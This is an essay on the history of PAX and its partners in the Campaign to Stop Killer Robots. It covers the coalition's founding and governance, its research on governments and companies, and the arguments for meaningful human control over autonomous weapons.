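# PAX and its partners in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

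## How PAX and its partners founded the campaign, 2009 to 2013

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven groups, including the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now called PAX), founded it in 2012 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition has since grown to more than 200 members in over 60 countries, according to *Killer Robots*, an overview on PAX's website.

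An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, with no human decision about each target. PAX points out that the person who switches it on therefore does not know exactly where or when it will strike. An armed drone with a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot still chooses the target and decides to fire. In its early years the campaign used the term "fully autonomous weapons" for weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. "Killer robots" was the popular name for them. The groups want the law to require meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding, judgement and time for someone to be responsible for each use of force.

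States have discussed these weapons since 2014 in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others support. The forum produced a pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but efforts there to ban landmines failed in 1996, as did efforts in 2006 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Both times campaigners turned to friendly governments and a separate negotiation, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* describes. These negotiations produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) called for another change of forum, after close to ten years of talks on autonomous weapons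 without a tangible result.

### The five groups and their earlier coalitions

IKV Pax Christi worked with local partners in conflict areas and sought political solutions to armed conflicts. Its security and disarmament team dealt with nuclear weapons, arms exports and the bombing of populated areas, and pressed states to carry out the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The organisation had become PAX by May 2014, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots included both names in its press release *Time for international action on killer robots*. It is separate from Pax Christi International and Pax Christi Flanders, though the three are confused in some lists.

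Human Rights Watch is an international human rights organisation with an Arms Division, which Steve Goose directed at the time. The division played a leading role in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions and in the ban on blinding lasers.

Article 36 is a small British organisation that researches and lobbies to prevent unacceptable harm from weapons. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded it in 2011 after working on the campaign against cluster munitions, which Nash had coordinated and Moyes had co-chaired.

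The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of academics and other experts in fields such as robotics, physics, philosophy and law. Its founders had studied military robots for years but knew little about running an international campaign.

Mines Action Canada, which dates from 1994, brought together more than 35 Canadian NGOs. It was the Canadian partner of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition.

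Apart from those in ICRAC, these people already knew one another. Jody Williams had worked with Mary Wareham, later of Human Rights Watch, in the landmine campaign, with which Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition while at Mines Action Canada. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces these careers through six disarmament campaigns and finds the same few organisations and individuals at the centre of campaign after campaign. PAX, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 also sat together on the steering committee of the International Network on Explosive Weapons, a coalition formed in March 2011 that opposes the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities.

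### Separate starts

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) was the first of the campaign's founders to take up the issue. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had been trying to interest the media in the subject since 2007, founded it in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In 2010 ICRAC held an expert workshop in Berlin and called for limits on armed robots, but few people outside the field took notice. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) records that Sharkey later told fellow campaigners that most of the time it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". Asaro recalled at the same meeting that the founders had looked to the Mine Ban Treaty and concluded that they needed NGOs, of which they had only a "very sketchy idea".

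IKV Pax Christi came to the subject of autonomous weapons through its work on drones. In May 2011, two of its policy officers asked in *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* whether unmanned systems made civilians in war zones safer (Oudes and Zwijnenburg, 2011). The question was timely in the Netherlands because the government had decided that spring to buy four surveillance drones that it might later arm. Most of the study concerns remotely piloted aircraft, targeted killings and the fear that people in Gaza described to the organisation's staff and partners. About four of its 35 pages of text discuss autonomy.

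Those pages contain much of the later debate. Oudes and Zwijnenburg explained that armed forces wanted more autonomy because autonomous robots need fewer operators, react faster than people, and can carry on when the radio link fails. They thought complete autonomy was still far off and that a human would probably always remain the last link before an attack. Their main objection was that the law of war assumes someone can answer for the violence used, and they could not see whether that would be the manufacturer or the programmer if a machine killed civilians. They also doubted that software could make the judgements war demands, such as whether a force may attack an anti-aircraft gun on the roof of a school or an enemy unit sheltering in a busy market. They argued that only human judgement could take account of the dignity of the civilians in danger, so autonomous weapons seemed unsuitable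 for war zones.

They acknowledged that the line was hard to draw. Their example was Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun made by Thales that shoots down incoming projectiles because people are too slow to do it. They accepted that it protected soldiers, but they also cited a 2007 accident in which an error in a weapon of this type killed nine people and wounded 14 during a South African test. They were firm that "humans must remain in control if they engage in warfare," but much more cautious on policy. They asked for public debate, ethical and legal checks on new weapons before use, and figures on civilian casualties. They reported ICRAC's appeal for arms control but did not themselves call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

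Article 36 did so in March 2012. Moyes had raised the idea as early as 2008 but found little support in the organisation he then worked for, and starting a new one with Nash left him free to pursue it. Human Rights Watch followed on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* warned about weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention, which some experts thought possible within 20 to 30 years. It argued that such weapons would be unlikely to comply with international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and called for a pre-emptive ban.

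The Dutch study came out 18 months earlier, but the campaign had reason to call *Losing Humanity* the first detailed NGO report on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* dealt only with these weapons and distinguished them from drones, while the Dutch study had treated the two together. By a lucky coincidence, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons two days later, the first such policy by any government. Human Rights Watch (2013) described the directive as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, though one that officials could waive and that would last ten years at most.

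### Why large organisations took up the issue in 2012

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had followed the subject since 2007 as an example of a cause that the big humanitarian organisations ignored. She argues that a few "gatekeepers" decide which weapons become an international issue. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. Both had at first dismissed killer robots as too close to science fiction. She dated the start of the change to September 2011, when the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, spoke about autonomous weapons and the law, and said it became dramatic with the Human Rights Watch report.

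Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen disagree. They reread Kellenberger's speech and found no call to action in it. He noted that nobody had yet used such systems as weapons and asked his audience to consider their possible humanitarian advantages. Wareham told them in an interview that the subject first appeared in an internal Human Rights Watch planning memo in October 2011 and then circulated in the office for about a year "with no particular urgency". On their reading, it became more urgent for Human Rights Watch when Article 36 called for a ban, because Human Rights Watch did not want to leave the issue to others. A ban also suited people who had spent their careers winning bans, whereas regulation would have meant technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, where ICRAC had the expertise.

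Neither account fits the dates perfectly. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, a World Politics Review introduction to her 2014 book, Carpenter wrote that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report. Seven of them had formed the committee a month before the report appeared, so its publication cannot have drawn them in. Her broader point still holds, because Human Rights Watch called the meeting where they formed it. The rival account is right that Article 36 acted first, but its claim about motive is an inference from the order of events. Human Rights Watch (2020) gave a plainer reason, recalling that it had looked closely at military investments and at warnings from scientists, including Sharkey.

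The case of PAX supports Carpenter somewhat more than her critics. PAX, a medium-sized organisation with good connections in the disarmament world, published its doubts about autonomous weapons in 2011, but no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch acted. This is weak evidence, though, because PAX had not asked anyone to join a campaign.

### New York, October 2012

The founding meeting took place in New York on 19 October 2012. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch had invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss what to do about military investment in artificial intelligence. Asaro mentioned a wider summit of humanitarian disarmament campaigners in the city that month, which may be why so many of them were available. The activists at the meeting agreed on a name and a goal, a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. They also made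 themselves the steering committee, which would govern the campaign and invite other NGOs to endorse it.

Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* contains the list of the seven founders:

- Article 36
- Human Rights Watch
- IKV Pax Christi
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control
- Mines Action Canada
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other women laureates had established in 2006
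- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a scientists' organisation that works against weapons of mass destruction

PAX was therefore a founder in the strict sense, although it states on its website that it helped set up the campaign in 2013, the year of the public launch.

The sources disagree about the date of the meeting. *Killer Robots* (Struyk and Ekelhof, 2014) puts it in October 2011, and Miriam Struyk, then a programme director at IKV Pax Christi, signed that article as a co-founder of the campaign. But 2011 is almost certainly a mistake. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) gave the date as 19 October 2012 in a press release six months after the event, and Wareham and the campaign's review of its first year also give October 2012. The earlier date would also fit poorly with later events, because in October 2011 Human Rights Watch had only just put the subject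 into a planning memo, and Article 36 did not call for a ban until five months later.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a third date, 17 November 2012, and a different list of seven organisations. They include PAX but replace ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash with Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a Latin American network. The campaign's own documents deserve preference because they are closer to the event. The two scholars also describe Human Rights Watch as inviting Sharkey in only after the NGOs had settled on a campaign. If ICRAC was at the founding meeting, as the campaign reported, the scientists were involved earlier than this account suggests.

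### London, April 2013

The committee soon grew to nine organisations when the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom joined, along with the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, which had helped persuade the Japanese government to ban landmines. The campaign classed IKV Pax Christi, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and the Japanese association as national organisations and the other five as international. Wareham became the first coordinator while remaining on the staff of Human Rights Watch.

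On 22 April 2013, the day before the launch, the committee held a conference at Amnesty International's building in London for about 65 people from 30 organisations. IKV Pax Christi sent four people, including Struyk and Wim Zwijnenburg, co-author of the 2011 study. Struyk led the workshops on ethics with Asaro and those on communications with Wareham. The ethics group concluded that an argument from rights was stronger than one from consequences, since an opponent could reply that precise machines might one day spare more civilians than soldiers do. The communications group had difficulty with drones, because several of the organisations present campaigned against them. Wareham reported that the coalition would not extend its demand to armed drones. The campaign was therefore narrower than IKV Pax Christi's own work, which had covered both autonomous weapons and armed drones.

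Other questions stayed open. Moyes reported broad agreement that humans must control attacks, but much less agreement on what control meant. Someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on, for example, adds very little control. Participants in the legal workshop thought it was too early to define the weapons, and the group on international outreach advised against choosing a forum for a treaty before the campaign had studied governments' positions.

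The public launch followed on 23 April, with a news conference at the Frontline Club and a "friendly" robot in Parliament Square. The campaign demanded that states ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law, before anyone had built them. It offered journalists nine spokespersons: three from Human Rights Watch, three from ICRAC, two from Article 36, and Williams. None came from IKV Pax Christi. The list is limited evidence, because a London event naturally favoured British and English-speaking voices, but it fits the picture of a Dutch founder that helped prepare the arguments and let others present them in public.

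Governments responded faster than the campaigners had reason to expect. At the end of May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to adopt national moratoria, and 20 of them spoke on the subject at the Human Rights Council. Only Britain openly opposed a ban. By November the campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries. That month the CCW's annual meeting considered a French proposal to hold four days of expert talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014. A single objection would have blocked the proposal, but nobody objected, and the meeting adopted it on 15 November to applause from the campaigners in the room.

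## How the groups divided the work under Human Rights Watch's coordination, 2013 to 2021

The coalition grew quickly after governments agreed to hold talks. It had 48 member organisations in November 2013 and 129 six years later, according to Slijper's *Slippery Slope* (2019). Yet in October 2018 it was still not a legal entity and had no chair. The steering committee governed it under rules that members had agreed at the launch in April 2013 and had since revised.

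### How the steering committee made decisions

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018) required the committee to seek consensus and, if that failed, to decide by a simple majority of those present. Meetings in person needed more than half of the members, so at least six of the eleven organisations had to attend, and if only six came, four could carry a vote. In decisions by email, silence counted as assent. These rules gave no member a veto, whereas the campaigners had seen single governments block agreement in the CCW.

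The steering committee had eleven member organisations in 2018. The document gives the number as ten but lists eleven, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), from the same month, lists six international organisations, one regional network and four national groups. All nine members from 2013 remained, and Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a network of NGOs that deals with armed violence in Latin America and the Caribbean, had joined. The committee wanted more members from the Global South, especially from Africa and the Middle East, but no more than twelve in total, which left room for one more.

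Committee members received no payment, so PAX bore the cost of its two representatives, Miriam Struyk and Daan Kayser, who led its project on autonomous weapons. The committee aimed to meet in person twice a year, and in 2018 it added a conference call every six weeks. It could ask an organisation to step down for missing more than three meetings in a row or for leaving messages unanswered for over six months.

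Mines Action Canada managed the campaign's money. In April 2018 the committee made Paul Hannon, one of the group's two representatives, treasurer. His organisation signed an agreement with the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation so that donations to the campaign would be tax-exempt. Mines Action Canada and the coordinator both had to sign for any spending. Mines Action Canada sent financial reports to the coordinator every month and to the committee every quarter.

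Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch, remained coordinator throughout this period. She was responsible for the notes of committee meetings, prepared the budget, and handled NGOs' applications to join with the campaign's staff. Human Rights Watch also had two representatives of its own on the committee, Steve Goose and Bonnie Docherty. The voting rules gave it no more weight than PAX or any other member, but it probably had more influence over what the committee considered than those rules suggest.

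### Specialists within the coalition

Human Rights Watch also wrote the campaign's reports on UN meetings. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016) describes the CCW's third round of expert talks, which 94 countries attended in April 2016. Wareham worked from notes by Docherty, two Harvard students and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which also collected governments' statements online and published a daily bulletin, the *CCW Report*. Wareham and Jacqulyn Kantack, who also worked for Human Rights Watch, used almost the same method for *Report on Activities* (2020), on the annual CCW meeting of November 2019.

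Only NGOs could join the campaign, so it encouraged individual roboticists, ethicists and other scientists to take part by joining ICRAC. Companies, think tanks and members of parliament could only endorse the campaign's demand. ICRAC sent seven academics to the April 2016 talks. Three ICRAC members, Denise Garcia, Heather Roff and Lucy Suchman, also addressed the governments as invited experts. In October 2019, Liz O'Sullivan, a technology worker, spoke for ICRAC at a campaign event in New York.

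Article 36 concentrated on what new rules should require of states. At the April 2016 talks, it handed out briefing papers on human control over individual attacks, on British policy, and on whether national legal reviews of new weapons were an adequate safeguard. Richard Moyes also wrote a paper with Roff on meaningful human control and artificial intelligence. The division of labour was not strict, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic also published a 16-page report on meaningful human control at the same talks.

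PAX sent Struyk, Kayser, Roos Boer and the arms trade researcher Frank Slijper to Geneva that week. It made a statement in its own name, as did eight other members. PAX and the Women's International League had also attended the German chair's informal consultations before the meeting. PAX was by then taking part in the diplomacy directly, whereas it had supplied none of the spokespersons at the London launch.

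### The campaigner's kit

Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada compiled the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* in March 2019 and updated it in February 2020. It is a handbook for NGOs that want to lobby their own governments. Its main chapters roughly match the work each group did in the coalition.

| Subject | Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the campaign | Mary Wareham | Campaign coordinator, Human Rights Watch |
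| Legal arguments | Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen | Harvard's human rights clinic; Docherty also Human Rights Watch |
| Global security; human control | Noel Sharkey | ICRAC |
| Gender and bias | Ray Acheson | Women's International League for Peace and Freedom |
| Racism and intersectionality | Hayley Ramsay-Jones | Soka Gakkai International |
| Advocacy and lobbying; national campaigns | Erin Hunt | Mines Action Canada |
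| Parliaments | Willem Staes | Pax Christi Flanders |
| Scientists' letters | Daan Kayser | PAX |
| Military personnel | John MacBride and Lode Dewaegheneire | Consultant and retired Canadian officer; independent expert |
| Media work | Clare Conboy | Campaign staff |

None of the kit's authors, who were writing for activists, is from Article 36. Sharkey wrote the chapter on human control, although Article 36 had published several papers on the subject. This fits Article 36's specialism, since it wrote its papers for diplomats and lawyers.

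In his chapter on organising an open letter from scientists, Kayser advised campaigners to publish it a few days before a parliamentary debate or a decision on new weapons, when journalists and politicians would have a reason to read it. The letter should make a precise demand and mention the benefits of artificial intelligence, because researchers would dislike a text that only criticised their field. Campaigners should first win over a few prominent scientists, whose names would attract others. Kayser also thought scientists should circulate the letter themselves, since many valued their independence and did not want to be publicly associated with activists.

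His model was a letter from Belgium, where several of the partners had worked together. Pax Christi Flanders, which is separate from PAX, drafted a parliamentary motion for a ban at the end of 2016, and the opposition Green Party introduced it. Parliament decided to hear experts first. In December 2017, just before the hearing, 88 Belgian scientists called on their government to support a ban. Kayser gave evidence at the hearing, Wareham wrote an opinion article for the Belgian press, and Sharkey recorded a video message answering politicians' concerns. The campaigners also commissioned or cited a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of Belgians wanted the government to support a ban.

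The governing parties would not vote for an opposition text, but in June 2018 they submitted their own, and parliament adopted it in July. The non-binding motion asked the government to take a leading role in starting talks on a legal prohibition and to ensure that the Belgian army never used killer robots. Staes, who described the campaign for the kit, considered the poll a "real game-changer" because it showed majorities for a ban among the voters of every party. He also concluded that local peace groups often did better to let outsiders speak, since politicians already expected such groups to oppose weapons. This is a good practical reason for a coalition in which PAX, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC could each lend a different kind of authority.

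### PAX in Europe and the Netherlands

PAX worked mainly on Europe. For *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), it sent written questions to European governments and combined their answers with public information to show where the governments agreed and differed. PAX alone published the report, but the acknowledgements thank Wareham and Kantack of Human Rights Watch, so the partners helped with the research. *Crunch Time* (Kayser and Beck, 2018) updated the survey from governments' statements, and a third edition followed in 2019.

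When it launched the 2018 edition at the UN in Geneva, PAX reported broad agreement among European states that there was a limit beyond which more autonomy in weapons would be unacceptable, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that the talks should lead to concrete policies. Campaigners could use this to show a government that its neighbours shared its concerns. But when Wareham and Kantack listed 30 states in favour of a ban in October 2019, the only European ones were Austria and the Holy See. France and Britain opposed any new international law on the subject. Belgium was not on the list, 15 months after its parliament's motion.

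The third edition, PAX's *Convergence* (2019), tracked the negotiations in detail, including disputes over individual words. The chair's draft of August 2019 proposed work on the "clarification, consideration [and development]" of a framework for these weapons. The brackets meant that governments had not yet accepted the word "development", which implied that they might write something new. In November, the CCW included the word in its expert group's mandate. Russia and the United States still argued that existing law was sufficient.

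PAX also had mixed results at home. At the talks of April 2016, the Netherlands announced a new policy of not supporting the deployment of weapons that lacked meaningful human control, the standard for which PAX and its partners were campaigning. But it refused to support a moratorium, considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, and promised only to review its policy in five years. Campaigners met Dutch delegates in Geneva that week, and Wareham found 11 Dutch-language articles about the talks, more than in any other language except English. PAX was well placed to create that interest and to press the government, but neither the timing nor the press coverage proves that its lobbying produced the policy. In October 2019, the Netherlands was still not on the list of states that supported a ban.

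### The surveys of technology and arms companies

PAX's research on industry was its most distinctive contribution. The campaign's rules barred companies from joining the coalition, but the campaign urged robotics firms to promise that they would not build fully autonomous weapons, as the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics had done in August 2014. PAX checked which other companies had taken a position. It planned four reports under the title *Reprogramming War*, on states, technology companies, the arms industry, and universities and research institutes.

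In its 2019 report *Don't be evil*, PAX rated 50 technology companies from 12 countries on their risk of contributing to lethal autonomous weapons, based on their public statements, policies and any relevant military contracts. The companies worked in areas including hardware, AI software and pattern recognition, according to PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* reported that only seven followed what PAX considered best practice. One of the seven was Google. Its employees had protested in 2018 against its work on Project Maven, which applied AI to images from military drones, and the company had decided not to renew the contract. PAX placed Amazon and Microsoft in the highest risk group because they had not ruled out contributing to such weapons.

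Slijper carried out the second survey, of 50 arms producers, and published it in November 2019. He chose companies for the size of their military sales or because their products were particularly relevant. He asked three questions about each:

- Did it develop technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
- Did it work on weapons with increasing autonomy?
- Had it committed itself not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons?

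He found four cases of best practice, 16 of medium concern and 30 of high concern. The last group included Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the United States, the Chinese company AVIC, Israel Aerospace Industries and the Turkish state-owned company STM.

STM makes the Kargu, a loitering munition (a small armed drone that can wait in the air for a target). The company was adding AI to it, including facial recognition, and advertised that it could attack autonomously once someone had entered the target's coordinates. Slijper thought loitering munitions were the weapons most likely to become fully autonomous. They were also fairly small and cheap, so many governments and armed groups might obtain them.

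The survey rated a company a high concern if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer, though some such companies may have had internal rules they chose not to disclose. A good rating depended partly on a company's own description of its policy. Some replies hardly addressed the question. ST Engineering of Singapore, for example, answered that it complied with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had signed. The survey is therefore better evidence of how few arms makers would make a public commitment than of how much control their weapons left to people. It was still useful to a campaign for binding law because it showed how little voluntary promises covered.

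The work on universities led to a booklet for campaigners, PAX's *Save your university from killer robots* (2021). Its examples include a university that promised not to develop killer robots after professors and students around the world boycotted it, and a five-year Australian project, worth 9 million Australian dollars, to build ethics into autonomous weapons. One of the two universities involved in the project, the University of New South Wales, employed Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had been in the campaign's delegation in 2016 and had sent video messages to the Belgian parliament.

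### Joint and separate publications

The groups published in three ways. The first was in the campaign's own name, which required the steering committee's approval. These texts include statements to the UN, meeting reports, the campaigner's kit and a paper on the elements of a treaty, which the campaign presented in Geneva on 13 November 2019. As a committee member, PAX shared responsibility for all of them, but readers cannot tell from the texts what it argued for or against in committee.

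Far more of PAX's visible work consists of reports that it published alone and the whole campaign then used. A list of resources on the campaign's website places *Keeping Control* and *Where to Draw the Line*, a 2017 PAX study of weapons with automated functions, among the campaign's own statements and briefing notes. The campaign's *Don't be evil* page does the same for the technology survey. When the European Parliament passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in September 2018, the campaign's *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) referred readers to *Keeping Control* for the views of individual governments. Publishing alone let PAX criticise named companies without first getting the agreement of ten other organisations, and it gave the campaign research that it did not have to pay for or defend as its own.

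The third way was for two or more groups to sign a text together. Human Rights Watch regularly did this with Harvard's clinic. PAX often spoke alongside its partners at events but kept its publications separate. On 13 November 2017, the first day of the CCW's formal expert talks, it took part in a lunchtime briefing on the reasons for a ban, chaired by Wareham. The programme appears in *The Urgent Need to Retain Human Control of Weapon Systems*, in the same bulletin as Wareham (2017), and lists a different publication for each speaker to present. Kayser spoke about European governments and human control, Garcia of ICRAC about international security, Ara Marcen Naval of Amnesty International about human rights, and Moyes about how new law could help states review weapons.

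Struyk moderated another campaign session in Geneva on 9 April 2018. Allison Pytlak of the Women's International League was on the panel, and much of the discussion was about cyber operations and the difficulty of defining them, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018). PAX also took part in the official talks in its own name. The United Nations (2018) listed it separately from the campaign in its report on that year's meetings, along with Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and Mines Action Canada. These examples do not show how often PAX also signed letters or statements with particular partners.

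## How a call for a ban became a proposal to prohibit and regulate

In 2013 the campaign wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. Today it wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The groups opposed these weapons for different reasons, which did not all support the same kind of law.

### The moral objection

PAX made its case for a ban in *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), which gave eight objections to killer robots. The first was the moral objection that killing without meaningful human involvement is inherently abhorrent. The report took its central question from Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, who had asked whether it might be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. If it is, improving the technology would not remove the objection.

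Defenders of the weapons say that robots would not kill out of anger, panic or revenge. Ekelhof and Struyk replied that a vengeful commander could still send a robot, and that emotions also hold soldiers back. In Syria, for example, soldiers had deserted when the state told them to kill civilians. Ekelhof and Struyk also relied on the Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war that protects people through "the principles of humanity" and public conscience where no treaty applies. They argued that using a weapon citizens so strongly reject should count as a violation of international law.

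Three of the other objections were legal, and Human Rights Watch shared them. The remaining four concerned politics and security. PAX warned that governments would go to war more easily if they risked no soldiers, and could more easily hide what they did. It also warned that the weapons would terrify and anger the people living under them, and that other states and armed groups would copy them. Ekelhof and Struyk illustrated the point about secrecy by describing how US military lawyers had separately approved the Predator drone for surveillance and the Hellfire missile, then decided that the armed drone needed no new review. Much of their evidence on these four points came from drones with human pilots, so it counts against remote warfare in general at least as much as against autonomy.

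A later PAX booklet, whose timeline ends in 2018, turned the moral objection into a standard. PAX wanted the selection and attack of each target to be controlled by a human operator who had enough information about the situation on the ground and enough time to think. It did not object to weapons that take off, navigate or refuel by themselves. PAX has since studied how artificial intelligence, automatic target recognition and swarms of weapons could make such control harder to keep.

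### The legal case

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued mainly from law. Their chapter in the Campaign's kit for campaigners begins with distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants. When fighters don't wear uniforms, soldiers have to judge people's intentions from their tone of voice, facial expressions and body language, and the clinic thought machines would be worse at this. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have decided, and programmers cannot foresee every situation in which a weapon would have to apply it.

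The clinic's third point was that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for a robot's actions. A robot cannot form a criminal intent or suffer a punishment. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it and failed to act, and these conditions would rarely be met with an unpredictable machine. Suing the manufacturer would be difficult too. In the United States, for example, arms makers are immune if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military.

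Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also written with the clinic, extended the case to policing. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A machine could not talk someone down, and a person facing one might not know how to behave, so it could mistake fear for a threat. The report examines six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its privacy argument is that developing and training such weapons would probably require mass surveillance, so the harm would begin before anyone used them. On discrimination, Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada had already warned in the campaigner's kit that human biases are "baked into the algorithms" and that the few people able to write them come mostly from privileged backgrounds.

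Much of this case depends on what machines cannot do, which is a weakness. In 2013 Noel Sharkey of ICRAC told British parliamentarians that computer vision could just about tell a human from a car. By 2025 Human Rights Watch was describing commercial systems that, according to their makers, can identify weapons in live video. It doubted that software would ever read people as well as people do, but added that even a machine that did so would violate human dignity. The legal case then depends on the moral objection that PAX had put first.

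### How much supervision is enough

Most governments say they want to keep humans in control. ICRAC added the question of whether the human in a given system could actually exercise that control. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' kit, Sharkey based his answer on research into how people supervise machines. People reason in a fast, automatic way that works for riding a bicycle, and in a slow, deliberate way that serious decisions need. Deliberate reasoning fails easily under stress or time pressure, and automatic reasoning then takes over.

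When people reason automatically, they ignore doubt and invent explanations. An operator watching people load rakes onto a truck in a war zone may mistake the rakes for rifles. People reasoning this way also favour whatever the computer suggests, which researchers call automation bias, and they overlook missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to an operator who hasn't noticed the wolf attacking his goats.

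Sharkey adapted an existing scale for machinery into five levels of control over weapons.

| Level | What the human and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable only if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
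| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's evidence is strongest for level 3. In studies of people supervising Tomahawk missiles, operators at that level tended to accept the computer's recommendations even when they were wrong. Operators at level 1 were a little slower when the computer was right but did well when it was wrong. His verdict on level 4 is a reasonable inference from these results and from how time pressure affects judgement. He called the levels "thought tools" and did not consider them definitive.

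### Control as a rule for a treaty

Article 36 worked on what the law should demand. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, credit Article 36 with introducing the concept of meaningful human control, which they call crucial but "still quite fuzzy". PAX adopted the phrase early. In 2014 Ekelhof and Struyk urged states to start developing language on meaningful human control, and also demanded a ban.

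The coalition later explained why it preferred this wording to the alternatives that some governments proposed. In Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that "control" is stronger and broader than "judgment" or "intervention". "Meaningful" rules out control that is only superficial. She divided the idea into three parts:

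- **The decision:** the operator understands the surroundings and the weapon, and has time to deliberate.
- **The technology:** the weapon is predictable and reliable, passes on relevant information, and lets a human intervene after activation.
- **The operation:** limits apply to the area, the duration and the types of target.

None of these is sufficient alone. An operator with plenty of time, for example, has little control over a weapon nobody understands.

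Article 36, meanwhile, tried to avoid the argument over definitions that had occupied diplomats for years. In August 2019 Richard Moyes published a paper on "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data that a weapon treats as targets. For instance, a heat shape can represent a person, and a radar signal can represent an air defence site. Article 36 proposed starting with all weapons that apply force based on such patterns, so that states would not first have to agree on what autonomy is. States could then decide which of these weapons to ban and how to regulate the rest.

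Some weapons would be unacceptable whatever the degree of control. In *Autonomy in weapons systems*, Moyes (2019) supported a ban on all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. Article 36 (2020) based this ban on human dignity and also wanted to ban systems too complex for their users to understand. For the remaining weapons, it proposed positive obligations, which are duties to do something rather than prohibitions. In *Key resource*, Minor and Moyes (2020) introduced a leaflet in ten languages that explained the design with diagrams. The coalition also circulated its text. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Regulating autonomy* (2021), users would have to control the location, the duration and the kind of target.

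### An example: ten seconds to veto

Suppose an armed drone's software classifies several men loading long objects onto a truck as fighters. The drone will fire in ten seconds unless the operator stops it.

This is level 4 on Sharkey's scale. The operator has no time to find out whether the objects are rifles or rakes, and will probably trust the computer. Sharkey also objects that the drone fires if the operator does nothing. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but here doubt leads to an attack.

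Human Rights Watch would ask who weighed the harm to bystanders, and whether a court could convict an operator for failing to press a button in time. PAX would ask whether anyone decided to kill these men or merely failed to prevent it. Mines Action Canada would ask whose faces and clothes the software had been trained to treat as suspicious. Article 36 would ask what the sensors were looking for. It would ban the weapon if the target profile describes people, even if the operator had an hour to stop the attack. A weapon whose profile describes a type of military truck might be lawful if used within a small enough area and a short enough time.

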